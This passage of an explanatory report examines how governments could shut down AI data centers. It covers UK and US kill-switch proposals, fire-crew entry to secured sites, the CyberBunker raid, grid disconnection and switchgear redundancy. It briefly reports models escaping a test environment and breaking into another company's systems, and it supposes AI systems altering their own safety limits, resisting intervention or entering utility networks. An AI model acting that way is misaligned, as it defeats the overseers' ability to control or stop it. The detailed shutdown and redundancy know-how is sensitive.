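| What they must install | Equipment for carrying out a shutdown order, and a secure channel to the minister | The ability to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down |
| What they must rehearse | Regular emergency exercises | Nothing |
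| Penalty | A criminal offence, with no sentence specified | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Challenge | The High Court can cancel the measures or award compensation | The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order |

The British minister could act before a disaster if there were a reasonable likelihood of one. But this authority covers only AI systems that someone has made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to essential services. TechRound quotes Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, as saying that the amendment would also help if the government believed somebody was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. This is doubtful, because the amendment's definition would not cover a model that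 nobody outside the laboratory can use.

The US order can be issued only after an incident has occurred, although the incident need not hurt anyone. "Loss of control" includes a model that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, for instance by altering its own safety restrictions without permission. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Rep. Ted Lieu said that the case showed the need for mandatory safeguards, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But lawyers could argue about whether the bill would cover that case, because it is unclear whether the models were still in a test once they had reached another company's computers.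 The bill was not drafted in response to the disclosure, since its published text is dated July 13.

"Shutdown" also means different things in the two texts. The British minister could close a whole data center. The American bill covers models, which a company would normally stop through software without turning off the servers. The bill's list of actions is open-ended, so the Secretary could perhaps order a company to turn off its own servers. But many AI companies rent their servers, and the bill puts no duty on a landlord who only supplies the building and the power. At Pangyo, the operator and its tenant disagreed about cutting the power even while a fire burned in the basement.

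### The arguments and the state of the bills

Supporters of both measures want the government to have a reliable way to intervene before it needs one. Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that powerful systems could resist human intervention. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow a car to go fast.

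Some critics accept the basic idea. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI monitoring company RAIDS AI, told TechRound that an emergency shutdown should be the last resort, because by then "the warning signs have already been missed". TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that businesses that have built their work around a model would need a second one ready in case the government took the first offline. The American bill partly allows for this by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. The British text instead provides that businesses may be compensated. British ministers can't turn off data centers in the United States, and *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem'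 with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House of Commons debated Sobel's amendment on June 16 along with a large group of others, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The amendment evidently did not get into the bill, because Kelly reported in September that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones was proposing similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net".

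The government proposed its own amendment on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI-related cyber incidents occur and preventing repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. That purpose is quite different from closing a data center during an incident. Even so, Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

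In the United States, Rep. Ted Lieu was still pressing for his bill to pass within the year when he spoke to CNBC on August 6 (*AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The federal government has already restricted AI models without the bill, using export-control law in June against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. TechRepublic calls this a shutdown, while Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, described it in the June debate as withdrawing foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Either way, the government achieved this through a legal order to the company and did not need to cut any power.

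### If the operator refuses

The British amendment comes close to allowing officials to cut the power themselves. Ministers could make regulations that let the Secretary of State, or a person he or she designates, close premises, turn off systems and take any other action necessary to control the risk. The operator would get written notice as soon as reasonably practicable, which could be after the action was taken.

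The drafting has two weak points. First, officials could use these powers only if they reasonably believed that someone had broken, or was about to break, the rules on equipment, exercises and other preparations. Ignoring the shutdown order itself would count as a breach only if ministers made obeying it one of those rules, which the wording seems to permit. Second, the amendment gives no express right to enter by force. British courts usually expect clear words before accepting that Parliament has allowed officials onto private property, and "any other action necessary" may not be clear enough. In the long run, one subsection would help by making planning and licensing authorities take account of government guidance on using their powers to support the scheme. A council might then require an accessible cutoff before it approved a new data center.

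The American bill does not authorize officials to enter a site and cut its power. Homeland Security would have to verify that a company had obeyed, by inspecting the site if necessary, but an inspector who found the model still running could not turn it off. The department could impose fines only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which is slow for an emergency. The fines also might not make a large company comply. A fine of $20 million a day is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, but it only equals the daily AI revenue of a company that takes in $7.3 billion a year from AI.

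The remaining route is through the courts, where the Attorney General could sue. A federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours if the case is urgent enough, and could hold the company in contempt if it also defied the court. Under Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, when a party fails to do what a judgment requires, the court can appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. The court might eventually appoint an engineer to operate the switchgear, with US marshals to get the engineer into the site.

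## How responders get into a guarded site

A fire crew with the legal right to enter a data center still has to get through security that the operator designed to keep strangers away from the servers. Google describes six layers of security in a public video, starting with signs and fences at the edge of the property. Microsoft's public documentation describes fences, guards at the building entrance, a biometric check inside, and a metal detector at the door of the server floor. If the operator cooperates, responders don't have to break through these layers, but each one can still delay them.

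*Challenges to Incident Response at Secured Data Centers* (ASIS International, 2023) describes where crews lose time. It was written by Adam Barowy, who studies battery fires at UL's Fire Safety Research Institute, and Jasen Dodson, a battalion chief in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more than 200 data centers. They argue that operators have tightened security over the past decade, while lithium-ion batteries are making fire service visits more likely.

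### From the gate to the electrical room

Delays start at the vehicle gate. Some gates let in only one vehicle at a time, so fire engines have to queue, and a ladder truck may not fit through. Guards may have orders to record every license plate and every firefighter's ID. In extreme cases, Barowy and Dodson write, guards have inspected the undersides of fire vehicles before letting them in.

If five vehicles arrive together and the guards spend two minutes on each, the first crew loses two minutes and the last loses ten. This delay matters for a power cut because the people who can do the switching often arrive late. At Strasbourg, the utility's crew reached the site 28 minutes after the first firefighters. Guards may also stop a utility van even if they have learned to let fire engines through.

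The guards have a reason to check who is coming in, since an emergency brings dozens of strangers to the gate at once, but they can do it without holding up the fire engines. The operator and the fire service could agree in advance that emergency vehicles go straight in, and that the guards take the plate numbers from the gate camera and count the crews later.

The building entrance is usually designed for visitors who show identification and collect a badge one at a time. Firefighters arrive in groups with breathing apparatus and hose, so they need a wide door and someone to hold it open. Barowy and Dodson note that newer electronic locks have replaced simpler card systems that used to let crews in quickly.

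Inside, the crew has to find the right room. Neal and colleagues describe large buildings with long central hallways, where firefighters need very long hoselines or another way in. Server rooms often have an alarm panel that shows which detector went off, sometimes with a plan of the room, but the panel is just inside the door, so the crew has to find the room before they can use it.

Maps would help responders, but operators' security policies typically prohibit them. According to Barowy and Dodson, wall markings often don't identify hazards such as batteries or show people their location in the building. Some operators now spread lithium-ion batteries throughout the building, so knowing the way to the battery room is no longer enough.

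Mistakes take longer to fix when a crew is far from its truck. In IAFF's *Data centers are booming* (2025), an article from the North American firefighters' union, Dodson advises crews to carry in any tools they might need, because going back for them takes so long. He also warns of radio problems, which are most serious when a crew is lost.

Crews depend on an escort from the site's staff. Barowy and Dodson see this as helpful but also a risk, because a shift may have few staff and one person may be responsible for several buildings. Smoke could also injure the escort and leave the crew without a guide.

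An escort can lead only one crew at a time. The Microsoft building described earlier has an estimated 20 generators. If only one person on duty can find them and open the doors, the crews have to visit the generators one after another, and sending more firefighters won't speed this up.

The switchgear room may be the hardest door for the escort to open. US workplace safety rules require employers to keep a room with exposed live parts above 600 volts locked unless a qualified person is watching the entrance. A security guard may be able to open every corridor on the way but not this room. Firefighters don't normally operate switchgear themselves, so the crew also needs an engineer with them at the right cabinet.

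### What the fire service and the operator can prepare

Neal and colleagues advise fire departments to visit data centers before an emergency. They want company officers to arrange tours, meet the engineers and guards, and compare the fire department's emergency plans with the site's. Fire Engineering's *Firefighting Considerations in "Tech Hotels"* says the fire department is responsible for finding the data centers in its area. This is sensible because an operator that values secrecy may not contact the department.

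Responders also need some tact on tours. During one, a firefighter annoyed the building engineer by pretending to press the emergency power off button.

The main product of these visits is the pre-incident plan. Barowy and Dodson would have it cover the hydrants, the connections where fire engines can pump water into the building's sprinklers, the fire protection equipment and the building systems. They accept that some of this is commercially sensitive, but think operators can share the safety information without weakening security.

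For a power cut, the plan should also show every power source, how to isolate it, and who may operate it. It should name at least two people who can open each electrical room, with telephone numbers that work at night. The fire service needs its own copy, because if the only copy is in the guard post, the commander can't study it on the way, and smoke may make the post unusable.

Neal and colleagues consider a survey most important where an operator has converted an older building from another use, because the generators and diesel tanks may be in unexpected places. A crew that knows the standard layout of a new data center could waste a lot of time looking for them.

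Loudoun's fire service has written a data center response manual, and in 2023 a regional working group was reviewing it for use across Northern Virginia. The county was also working with data center companies on an interactive fire safety plan for their employees. IAFF reports that the fire department in Red Oak, Texas, began preparing before its first three large data centers opened and put one person in charge. Planning is easier before a site opens because the operator can still move a gate or add a door.

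Many American buildings have a key box, a small safe on an outside wall that holds keys for the fire department. The International Fire Code lets officials require one where locked doors would delay rescue or firefighting. If the operator changes a lock, it must tell the fire code official and supply the new key. The code also requires security gates across fire access roads to have an approved means of emergency operation.

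A key box helps only if it holds the keys the crew needs. It may hold the key to the front door but none for the electrical rooms. It can also hold an access card, but the card will work only if the electronic system recognizes it. An operator may reasonably be reluctant to leave keys to a whole data center on an outside wall. The operator could keep the full set at the guard post, but then the crew again depends on finding a guard.

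Building codes generally require many electronically locked exits to unlock when the fire alarm sounds, so that people inside can get out. The same doors may stay locked from the outside. The fire service should find out on a tour which doors do this, and should not plan an entry around them.

Fire officials can raise questions about access before an operator installs the locks. *Submission Process for Access Control Systems* (Shoaei, 2025) describes the requirements that the fire marshal's office and the land development department in Fairfax County, which borders Loudoun, have set for submitting and inspecting access-control and exit-door systems. The process applies to buildings in general, but asking how a crew gets in, as well as how the staff get out, would be most useful for a data center.

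Some of the other remedies cost very little. Barowy and Dodson want operators to mark the main gate, put a sign above both sides of every door, and label areas with particular hazards. Signs inside the building reveal little to outsiders, since only people the guards have admitted can read them. The site's contact person should wear a high-visibility vest, and green lights on security vehicles would help crews find the staff.

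The most valuable proposal may be to put the operator's staff in the command post and give the commander access to the building's cameras. One of the operator's engineers can then look for burning batteries on a screen and direct crews by radio without going into the smoke. A single engineer could guide several crews, which would ease the shortage of escorts. The cameras need electricity and a working network, so before ordering the power off, the commander should find out whether that will also shut off the cameras.

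### How long entry takes

No account from Loudoun includes a measured time from the gate to an electrical room. In Strasbourg, the guard reached the burning power room about two minutes after the alarm, but he worked there, the site was small, and he had no gate to pass.

Distance can delay responders on a large campus. IAFF reports that the new campuses at Red Oak may cover as much as 300 acres. A square of that area would be about 1.1 kilometers on each side. Driving across it takes two or three minutes, but a firefighter carrying equipment at 4 kilometers an hour would need more than 16. A crew that goes to the wrong building and has to walk to the right one could lose more time than all the checks at the gate take.

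A reasonable guess for a well-prepared visit is ten minutes from the gate to the door of a particular electrical room, with two minutes at the gate, three for the drive, and five for the walk indoors with an escort who can open every door. Without preparation, the trip could take half an hour, mostly spent waiting for identity checks and then for somebody with access to the room. It could take much longer if that person has to come from home.

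Fire departments could replace these guesses with measurements with almost no extra work. Neal and colleagues write that medical emergencies are the most frequent calls to data centers. On each call, the crew could note when it reached the gate and when it reached the patient. These times would show how long it takes to get past the guards and through the corridors, though they would somewhat underestimate the time needed to reach a switchgear room, because fewer people can open one than can open an office or a server room.

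### When the staff are gone or the doors don't respond

In a serious fire, the staff should leave the building, so the escort may be in a parking lot with everyone else. At Strasbourg, the staff were out within four minutes of the alarm. The commander's first task is then to find out who among them knows the electrical equipment, and the high-visibility vest helps with this. An engineer who can't safely go back in can still mark up a drawing and answer questions over the radio.

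If nobody is on the site, the incident commander needs to contact the operator's remote control room, where staff may be able to open doors and watch the cameras from another city. The staff will also need a way to confirm that the caller is the incident commander. The fire service and the operator should agree on this check in advance, because otherwise a cautious employee will spend the first few minutes looking for a manager.

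Remote help depends on the network, and the locks may too. A fire, a power failure, a cyberattack or an AI system that had got into the building's computers could disable the access-control system. The lawmakers behind the two AI proposals have this last kind of emergency in mind.

Physical security can slow down even a company's own employees in an emergency. On October 4, 2021, a command sent during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centers from the internet, and its services were down for about six hours. The company had to send engineers to the sites, and it later wrote that the physical security there had slowed them down.

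Mechanical keys solve part of this problem because they work without a network or electricity. They are useful only if the doors have keyed locks, the keys are labeled, and the fire service can reach them quickly. If a master key is lost, the operator may have to change locks across the site. A small, controlled set covering the route to each electrical room would be sensible. The crew should try the keys during a tour, because the operator may have changed a lock and forgotten to replace the key.

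Cutting the power can disable the doors. Card readers and lock controllers often have their own batteries, but these may not last through a long operation. A crew that shuts off one electrical room could find that its access card no longer opens the next. Crews can avoid being locked out by carrying the mechanical keys from the start and leaving someone at any door they will need again.

Keys let the crew reach the switchgear, but to operate it, the crew still needs the drawing and the people named in the pre-incident plan.

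### CyberBunker: entry against the operator's will

On September 26, 2019, German police entered the CyberBunker data center in Traben-Trarbach, whose operators had promised to keep customers online whatever any government did. According to BGH (2023), the judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of eight people involved, most of the customers' activity was criminal, including large online drug markets.

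The site was exceptionally hard to enter. It covered 13 hectares and included a former NATO bunker with more than 300 rooms on five underground floors. Several members of the group lived there. The German broadcaster DW described a fence, surveillance cameras and iron doors.

The town's mayor, who had worked in the bunker as a programmer, told DW (*Dark web Cyberbunker trial breaks new ground*, 2020) that only the colors on the walls distinguished one floor from another. Visitors often couldn't tell whether they were at ground level or far below it. The mayor had to give notice before visiting the new owner because of the guard dogs.

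Police began investigating in 2014. *Traben-Trarbachs Bunker-Malheur* (2019), an article on a German website about bunkers, describes nearly five years of analyzing digital evidence and five months of planning the entry. *Amt, aber anders*, a brochure from the state criminal police office (LKA Rheinland-Pfalz) about its work, confirms that the investigation took several years and that more than 600 officers and other personnel took part in the search. The five-month figure comes only from the website. The force included GSG 9, the federal police's elite tactical unit.

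DatacenterDynamics reports that none of the suspects was at the bunker data center when officers went in, and that police arrested seven people at a local restaurant and in Schwalbach, near Frankfurt. An informant had arranged the dinner at which police arrested the founders, according to dokumentarfilm.info's *NDR bespricht*, a summary of a television documentary. This is plausible, but the summary dates the dinner to spring 2019, months before the raid, which contradicts the other accounts.

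Keeping the suspects out of the bunker probably protected the evidence as well as the officers. According to the BGH judgment, the group's leader had once destroyed a server's hard disk after the authorities asked about a drug market on it, and his son had helped. People inside during the raid could have destroyed many more disks. In a forced power cut, people left inside could restart a generator or close a breaker without the crew noticing. But the operators are also the people who know the equipment, so without them the police would need to bring engineers who had studied the site beforehand.

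The published accounts don't give the time between the first officer reaching the fence and the police controlling the servers. That time would be a poor guide to a shutdown anyway, because the police wanted the data. Technical experts spent three months at the site copying it, according to LKA Rheinland-Pfalz. Investigators are often wary of switching off a running computer because its data may be encrypted and unreadable after a restart.

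The years of investigation wouldn't be necessary in an emergency either. The police needed them to build a criminal case, and prosecutors were trying something new in Germany by charging the people who ran the servers rather than those who ran the markets on them. The five months of planning are more relevant, because they presumably gave the police time to study the building, assemble a large force and choose an evening when the suspects would be out. A government that had to act within hours would have none of these advantages and would have to accept more danger to its officers or a longer delay getting in.

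Few operators would resist as this one was prepared to, and most data centers are above ground. An ordinary company has lawyers, shareholders and employees who don't want to go to prison, so its guards would most likely open the gate to police with a valid order. If the company objected but obeyed the law, the delay would come mainly from phone calls between the guards and the legal department.

The CyberBunker group ignored most complaints about its customers, but in a few cases it switched off a server after repeated reports of abuse. According to the BGH judgment, the group feared that its internet provider would otherwise block its addresses, or even disconnect the whole bunker. Disconnecting the bunker would have taken the drug markets offline without anyone entering the site, though the servers would have kept running.

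## Cutting the grid supply from outside the site

A utility can disconnect a data center from the grid without entering the site, by opening the breakers at the upstream substation, which is sometimes kilometers away. This works even if the guards don't cooperate or the doors won't unlock. The utility at Strasbourg cut the power this way because the fire had made the equipment on the site too dangerous to approach.

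Switching at a distance also protects the people doing it, because they don't have to stand in smoke beside damaged switchgear. Current jumping through the air between conductors there can release an explosive burst of heat and light (an arc flash). But the generators will still keep the servers on unless somebody has disabled them.

### From the incident commander to the control room

The incident commander normally asks the fire service's dispatch center to call the utility's control room, where operators monitor and switch the network day and night. The operator who answers must first verify the call, since a hoax could cut power to thousands of people. The simplest check is to hang up and call the dispatch center back on a number the utility already has. This takes a minute or two if the two organizations have exchanged numbers, and much longer if the request comes through the customer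 service line.

Next, the operator has to find every line that feeds the site. A street address may not be enough, because utilities label their equipment by substation and circuit, and the data center's account may be in the name of a subsidiary the firefighters don't know. The lines may come from different substations. A high-voltage line may also pass through the customer substation between two utility substations. It can then supply the site from either end, so the operator has to open it at both.

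More than one company may have to switch off equipment. On March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), the official investigation by Britain's electricity system operator, says that National Grid controlled the substation's 275,000-volt equipment and another company, SSEN, operated everything at lower voltages. The fire brigade needed both companies to switch off their equipment.

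The operator also has to look for automatic controls that could undo the disconnection. When the first transformer at North Hyde failed at 23:21, a standby transformer took over immediately and no customer lost power. A similar control could restore the supply from another source during a deliberate disconnection, so the operator should turn it off before disconnecting the supply.

For a large campus, the utility should also warn the regional grid operator. The Virginia grid kept running in July 2024 when 1,500 megawatts of data centers dropped off at once, and a 300-megawatt campus is much smaller than that. Disconnecting a campus of a gigawatt or more would be a comparable shock, and the grid operator may want a few minutes to prepare.

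Opening the breakers is the quickest part. At North Hyde, automatic protection detected the fault and disconnected the first transformer in about 110 milliseconds. A remote operator has to select each breaker and confirm the command, which might take a minute per line.

To confirm that the supply is cut, the operator should check that the control room's screens show each breaker open and no current flowing in any of the lines. The operator should also check the voltage on the customer's side of each breaker, because the current would also be zero if the data center had already switched to its generators and stopped drawing power from the grid. If there is still voltage, the operator may have missed a line, or the site's own generators may be feeding power back.

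The operator should then tell the commander exactly what has happened, for example "both grid lines are disconnected" rather than "the power is off". Finally, the operator marks the breakers in the control system so that the next shift doesn't close them.

With a plan agreed in advance, all this would probably take 10 to 15 minutes. This is an estimate because no utility seems to have published a timed exercise for a data center. Without a plan, the operator could easily spend half an hour working out which lines to open and who has the authority to ask.

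### Disconnected in minutes, safe in hours

The North Hyde fire shows how much longer it can take to make equipment safe to approach. The first fire engine arrived at 23:28 and stopped outside the fence. At 23:49, a second transformer tripped, and the substation lost its whole supply. A National Grid engineer was on site by 23:50, but the fire brigade didn't start fighting the fire until 05:36, more than six hours after its first engine arrived.

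The firefighters were waiting for written permits confirming that the equipment was isolated and grounded. According to National Grid's control room logs, the switching started at 01:35 and took four hours. Engineers could not isolate the equipment in the simplest way because of the fire, so they had to use additional isolation points at North Hyde and at another substation. They attached portable grounding cables by hand in several places and wrote a permit covering circuits at three locations. NESO considered the time reasonable under the conditions.

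National Grid had not given the fire brigade the site hazard information pack that British fire safety law requires. The brigade thought this probably made no difference, since engineers would have had to come and make the site safe anyway. A pre-incident plan can save time in finding the right people and breakers, but engineers still have to isolate and ground the equipment.

Disconnecting a burning data center should be simpler, because the fire is not at the upstream substation. The utility can open its breakers and leave them open, and it needs to ground the lines only if someone will work on them. But if the commander wants written assurance that crews can touch the equipment where the lines enter the site, getting it will probably take much longer than the disconnection.

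### Who else loses power

A large campus often has its own lines, so the utility can disconnect it without affecting anyone else. A smaller data center may share a line with offices, shops and homes. If the nearest breaker is damaged or can't be operated remotely, the utility may have to open one further upstream, which disconnects more customers.

The North Hyde outage cut power to 71,655 customers, closed Heathrow, Europe's largest airport, and affected a hospital, roads and railways. Three data centers also lost their grid supply, but NESO says they were able to continue operating on their backup generators. Switching off North Hyde to stop those data centers would therefore have caused the same wider disruption without shutting down the servers.

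The utility can reduce the harm by supplying the other customers another way. SSEN had restored about 42,000 of them by 00:47, less than an hour after the outage, though the last households waited until 12:24 the next day. If there is time before a deliberate disconnection, the operator could move the neighbors to another line. In a fire, it may be better to cut the line immediately and restore the neighbors afterwards, provided the rerouted power doesn't also reach the data center.

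The utility can also cut too little if a site has several feeds. Heathrow has three supply points, which it doesn't normally connect to each other, and only one of them lost power. The airport's engineers rearranged its private network by hand to use the other two, and had all its main substations live again by 06:25, more than six and a half hours after the outage. Data centers generally have equipment that does this automatically, so if the utility leaves one line live, the site may move its load to that line within seconds.

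Before cutting a shared line, the control room should check for customers who could be in danger without power, but its records may not be good enough. NESO found that Britain's network companies don't know which of their customers the government counts as critical national infrastructure. It also reported that neither it nor the two companies at North Hyde had known how badly losing one supply point could affect Heathrow.

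Cutting a shared line could also endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home. The Michigan Public Service Commission (2024) highlighted, in an order, an auditor's recommendation that Consumers Energy, one of the state's two largest electric utilities, contact these customers before a storm. An emergency disconnection leaves the utility no time to warn them, so the utility and the fire service should work out in advance who shares each line and record it in the pre-incident plan. If a hospital shares the line, the commander may prefer to have someone open the breakers on the data center site, even if that takes longer.

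### How quickly a crew arrives

Some substations have no remote control, and at others it can fail. In either case, the utility has to send a crew, and most of the delay depends on how far away the crew is and what else it is doing.

The closest published standards concern fallen power lines. A fallen line can stay live. Automatic protection failed to cut the power in 11.8% of cases on the local distribution network of PG&E, northern California's main utility, according to its *2025 Safety Performance Metrics Report* (2026). Police officers or firefighters therefore often guard the wire until the utility arrives. They are waiting for the same kind of help as an incident commander outside a data center.

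Michigan regulates how long first responders may have to guard a downed wire before the utility relieves them. Under the Michigan Administrative Code's *Wire down relief requests*, a utility must respond within 120 minutes in metropolitan areas and 180 minutes elsewhere at least 90% of the time, in all conditions, including storms. *MPSC Approves Larger Outage Credits & Rules for Better Service*, a report by the local radio station WHMI, says the regulator shortened the time first responders must stand guard when the state revised its service rules.

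Utilities don't always respond quickly to fallen wires. Michigan's regulator hired Liberty Consulting Group to audit Consumers Energy and DTE Electric. The auditors found Consumers Energy's response to fallen wires poor and told the company to set a date for reaching its own goal of securing wires within two hours. DTE Electric was improving in ordinary storms but performed badly in large ones, and it had missed its target of a one-hour median response.

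California's utilities have to report their response times to emergency calls. SDG&E, the San Diego utility, explains that the response time runs from when the utility receives the call to when a qualified person arrives. PG&E's average in 2025 was 29 minutes, and its median was 27.

| Utility or rule | Required, targeted or achieved | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Administrative Code, metropolitan areas | Required | 120 min, at least 90% of the time | Response to a request to relieve first responders guarding a fallen wire |
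| Michigan Administrative Code, other areas | Required | 180 min, at least 90% of the time | Same |
| DTE Electric, Michigan | Company target, missed by 2024 | 60 min, median | Response to a fallen wire |
| PG&E, California, 2025 | Achieved | 29 min average, 27 min median | Emergency call to arrival on site |
| National Grid, North Hyde, 2025 | Achieved | 29 min at most | First transformer failure to engineer on site |

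PG&E's average is about a quarter of Michigan's metropolitan limit, but an average and a limit aren't directly comparable. A utility could average 29 minutes and still take over two hours on its worst nights, which the Michigan rule is meant to control. Half an hour is a fair assumption for a crew's arrival on an ordinary night near a city, and it is close to the 35 minutes the Strasbourg crew took from the fire service's alert.

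Bad weather can quickly tie up utility crews. During a storm on December 24, 2025, SDG&E received 70 emergency orders, more than twice as many as on any other day that year. A data center fire would probably get priority, but the crews might already be working on the other side of the county.

Crews also need time to disconnect the supply after they arrive. PG&E doesn't report how long this takes for electricity, but it does for gas. In 2025, its median time to reach a gas emergency was 18 minutes, while its median time to stop the flow from a damaged distribution main was 82 minutes. Electrical switching should usually be faster, because gas crews may have to dig to reach a pipe. Even so, arrival times alone would greatly understate how long any utility takes to cut the supply.

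For a data center, the first person to arrive may be qualified to work on neighborhood lines but not in a high-voltage substation. If the lines start at two substations, the utility needs two crews or has to send one crew to both. In good conditions, a crew would need about 45 to 60 minutes to disconnect the supply, with half an hour for the journey and 15 to 30 minutes to enter the substation, identify the breakers and open them. In a bad storm, Michigan's two or three hours would be a safer assumption.

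Some of this time is easy to save. In 2026, PG&E plans to alert all its available responders at once when a public agency calls outside working hours, instead of calling them one after another. If each person has five minutes to answer and the first three don't, calling them in order adds 15 minutes.

### When remote control can't be trusted

An operator may lose remote control of a breaker because a communications link has failed or because someone has broken into the utility's computers. A break-in is worse, because the screen may show the breaker as open when it is closed, and the intruder may be able to close it after the operator opens it. The operator would have the same problem if an AI system had escaped its developers' control and reached the utility's network.

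The utility then has to rely on people at the substations. A crew switches the equipment from remote to local control, opens the breakers, and reports what it sees by radio or telephone. It should also open and lock the disconnect switches, which leave a visible gap in the circuit, so that nobody can restore the supply from a computer. For the crew's safety, the breakers have to open first, because most disconnect switches can't safely interrupt a large current.

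On December 23, 2015, the first publicly confirmed cyberattack to cause a power cut forced Ukrainian utilities to switch to manual operation. Starting at about 3:35 p.m., attackers disconnected seven of the distribution company Kyivoblenergo's 110,000-volt substations and 23 of its 35,000-volt substations for three hours. These figures come from *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, a North American electricity security center, and SANS, a cybersecurity institute.

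The attack hit three companies. Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016) quotes the US government's finding that about 225,000 customers lost power. According to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, staff on site had to restore the substations by hand. Power came back the same day, but all three companies were still running under what US investigators called "constrained operations" when the investigators published their findings two months later.

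These crews were closing breakers to restore power, while a crew disconnecting a data center would be opening them. In some ways the second job is easier, because the crew doesn't have to reconnect customers gradually to avoid overloading the network and needs to visit only one or two substations instead of 30. But the Ukrainian crews knew they had succeeded when the lights came on. A crew that opens a data center's lines may see no change in the building, so it has to measure the voltage to confirm that it opened the right breakers.

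The three hours also can't be turned into a time per substation, because the published figures don't include how many crews Kyivoblenergo sent or when each substation came back. They show that a distribution company can operate 30 substations by hand within an afternoon and evening. A utility that has automated more of its network would probably be slower, because it may have fewer staff who are used to manual operation.

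The attackers also flooded a call center with calls, so customers couldn't report outages. A fire service that had only the public number might not have gotten through either. It helps to have a direct line to the control room, a radio channel, or an agreed place to send someone in person.

More recently, coordinated attacks in Poland hit more than 30 wind and solar farms on December 29, 2025, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer security team. At the substations connecting the farms to the grid, the attackers damaged the devices that carry commands from the distribution company. The company lost remote control of the substations, but the farms kept generating electricity.

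The Polish case is closer to what a utility would face if it were trying to disconnect a data center. In Ukraine, the loss of control came with a blackout, but in Poland the farms stayed connected, and the operator would have had to send a crew to disconnect one. A data center whose upstream substation lost remote control in the same way would stay on the grid.

The attackers also reached a smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents, where a steam turbine shut down. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) credits the plant's operators with reacting quickly enough to keep the outage short and the heat on. It then took more than three months to establish how the attackers had got in. Control room staff can't wait for such findings before deciding whether to trust their screens. If they have serious doubts, they should send crews immediately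 and cancel them if the doubts prove unfounded.

If the utility lost remote control on an otherwise normal night, disconnecting one data center would take about an hour instead of 15 minutes. An attack on the whole utility would be much worse, because dozens of substations could need crews at the same time, as in a storm. The utility would have to decide whether to send its few qualified people to disconnect a data center or to restore power to a city. Disconnection would then more realistically take two to three hours, and only if the government or the incident commander had persuaded the utility to put the data center first.

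## Opening and securing the medium-voltage switchgear on site

If the utility can't disconnect a data center quickly, the operator's engineers can often do it themselves at the medium-voltage switchgear on the site. They can also be more selective than the utility, disconnecting one building and leaving its neighbors on. But they have to reach the switchgear or control it remotely, and at Strasbourg the fire kept everyone away from it.

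### What the equipment looks like

Medium-voltage switchgear is usually a row of steel cabinets in its own locked room, each cabinet a little taller than a person. Engineers call the row a board. Copper bars, known as the bus, carry power from one cabinet to the next. Most cabinets hold a single circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt a very large current. Incoming breakers connect the bus to the supply lines, and feeder breakers connect it to the transformers that serve the data halls and the cooling plant.

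In a common layout, the bus has two halves, each with its own incoming line. A tie breaker sits between the halves and normally stays open. Closing it lets one line supply the whole board.

Protective relays are small computers that measure the voltage and current in each circuit. When a relay detects a short circuit, it signals the breaker to open. According to *Starting Small* (Avery and Brimstein, 2020), a paper on reducing arc flash at industrial sites, most breakers then take three to five cycles of alternating current to open. That is 50 to 83 milliseconds on the American grid.

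The relays and breaker controls need electricity even when the main supply has failed. Shah, Ananthan and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide*, therefore recommend feeding the controls that switch between supplies from a UPS or a separate battery. In a shutdown, the crew needs this control power for its own switching, so it should be among the last things shut off. In a case described in NERC's *Substation Fires* (2019), a burning transformer cut off the supply to a station's battery chargers. After de-energizing the station, the utility disconnected the battery circuits to save the charge for switching after the fire.

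Interlocks block dangerous sequences of operations. One might stop a worker from pulling a closed breaker out of its cabinet, or from connecting a live bus to ground. Others keep two supplies from feeding the same bus. Shah and colleagues describe control logic that opens the tie breaker if it and both incoming breakers are closed at the same time. If an interlock blocks a step in the plan, the crew should stop and find out why, because the equipment is probably not in the state they think it is.

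### One breaker open, every server running

Suppose a building uses 12 megawatts and has two 13,800-volt lines, A and B, each able to carry the whole load. Each half of the switchgear supplies 6 megawatts. Both incoming breakers are closed and the tie breaker is open.

An engineer at the customer substation opens the breaker that feeds line A, which can carry the whole building, and half A of the board loses its voltage. The board's automatic transfer controls open incoming breaker A to separate the board from the dead line, then close the tie so that line B carries all 12 megawatts. In the example settings that Shah and colleagues give, the controls wait 20 milliseconds if they receive a signal that the upstream breaker is open, and half a second if they have to detect the loss from the voltage alone. The UPS supplies the servers during the transfer, so they all keep running.

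If the engineer instead opens incoming breaker A on the board itself, the tie may close, or it may stay open and leave half A dead, depending on how the operator has programmed the controls. The servers should survive this too, because smaller transfer schemes further down the chain can usually switch each data hall to a second feed from half B. In the settings above, the next level down waits one second and the level below that a second and a half, to give the board above them time to act first.

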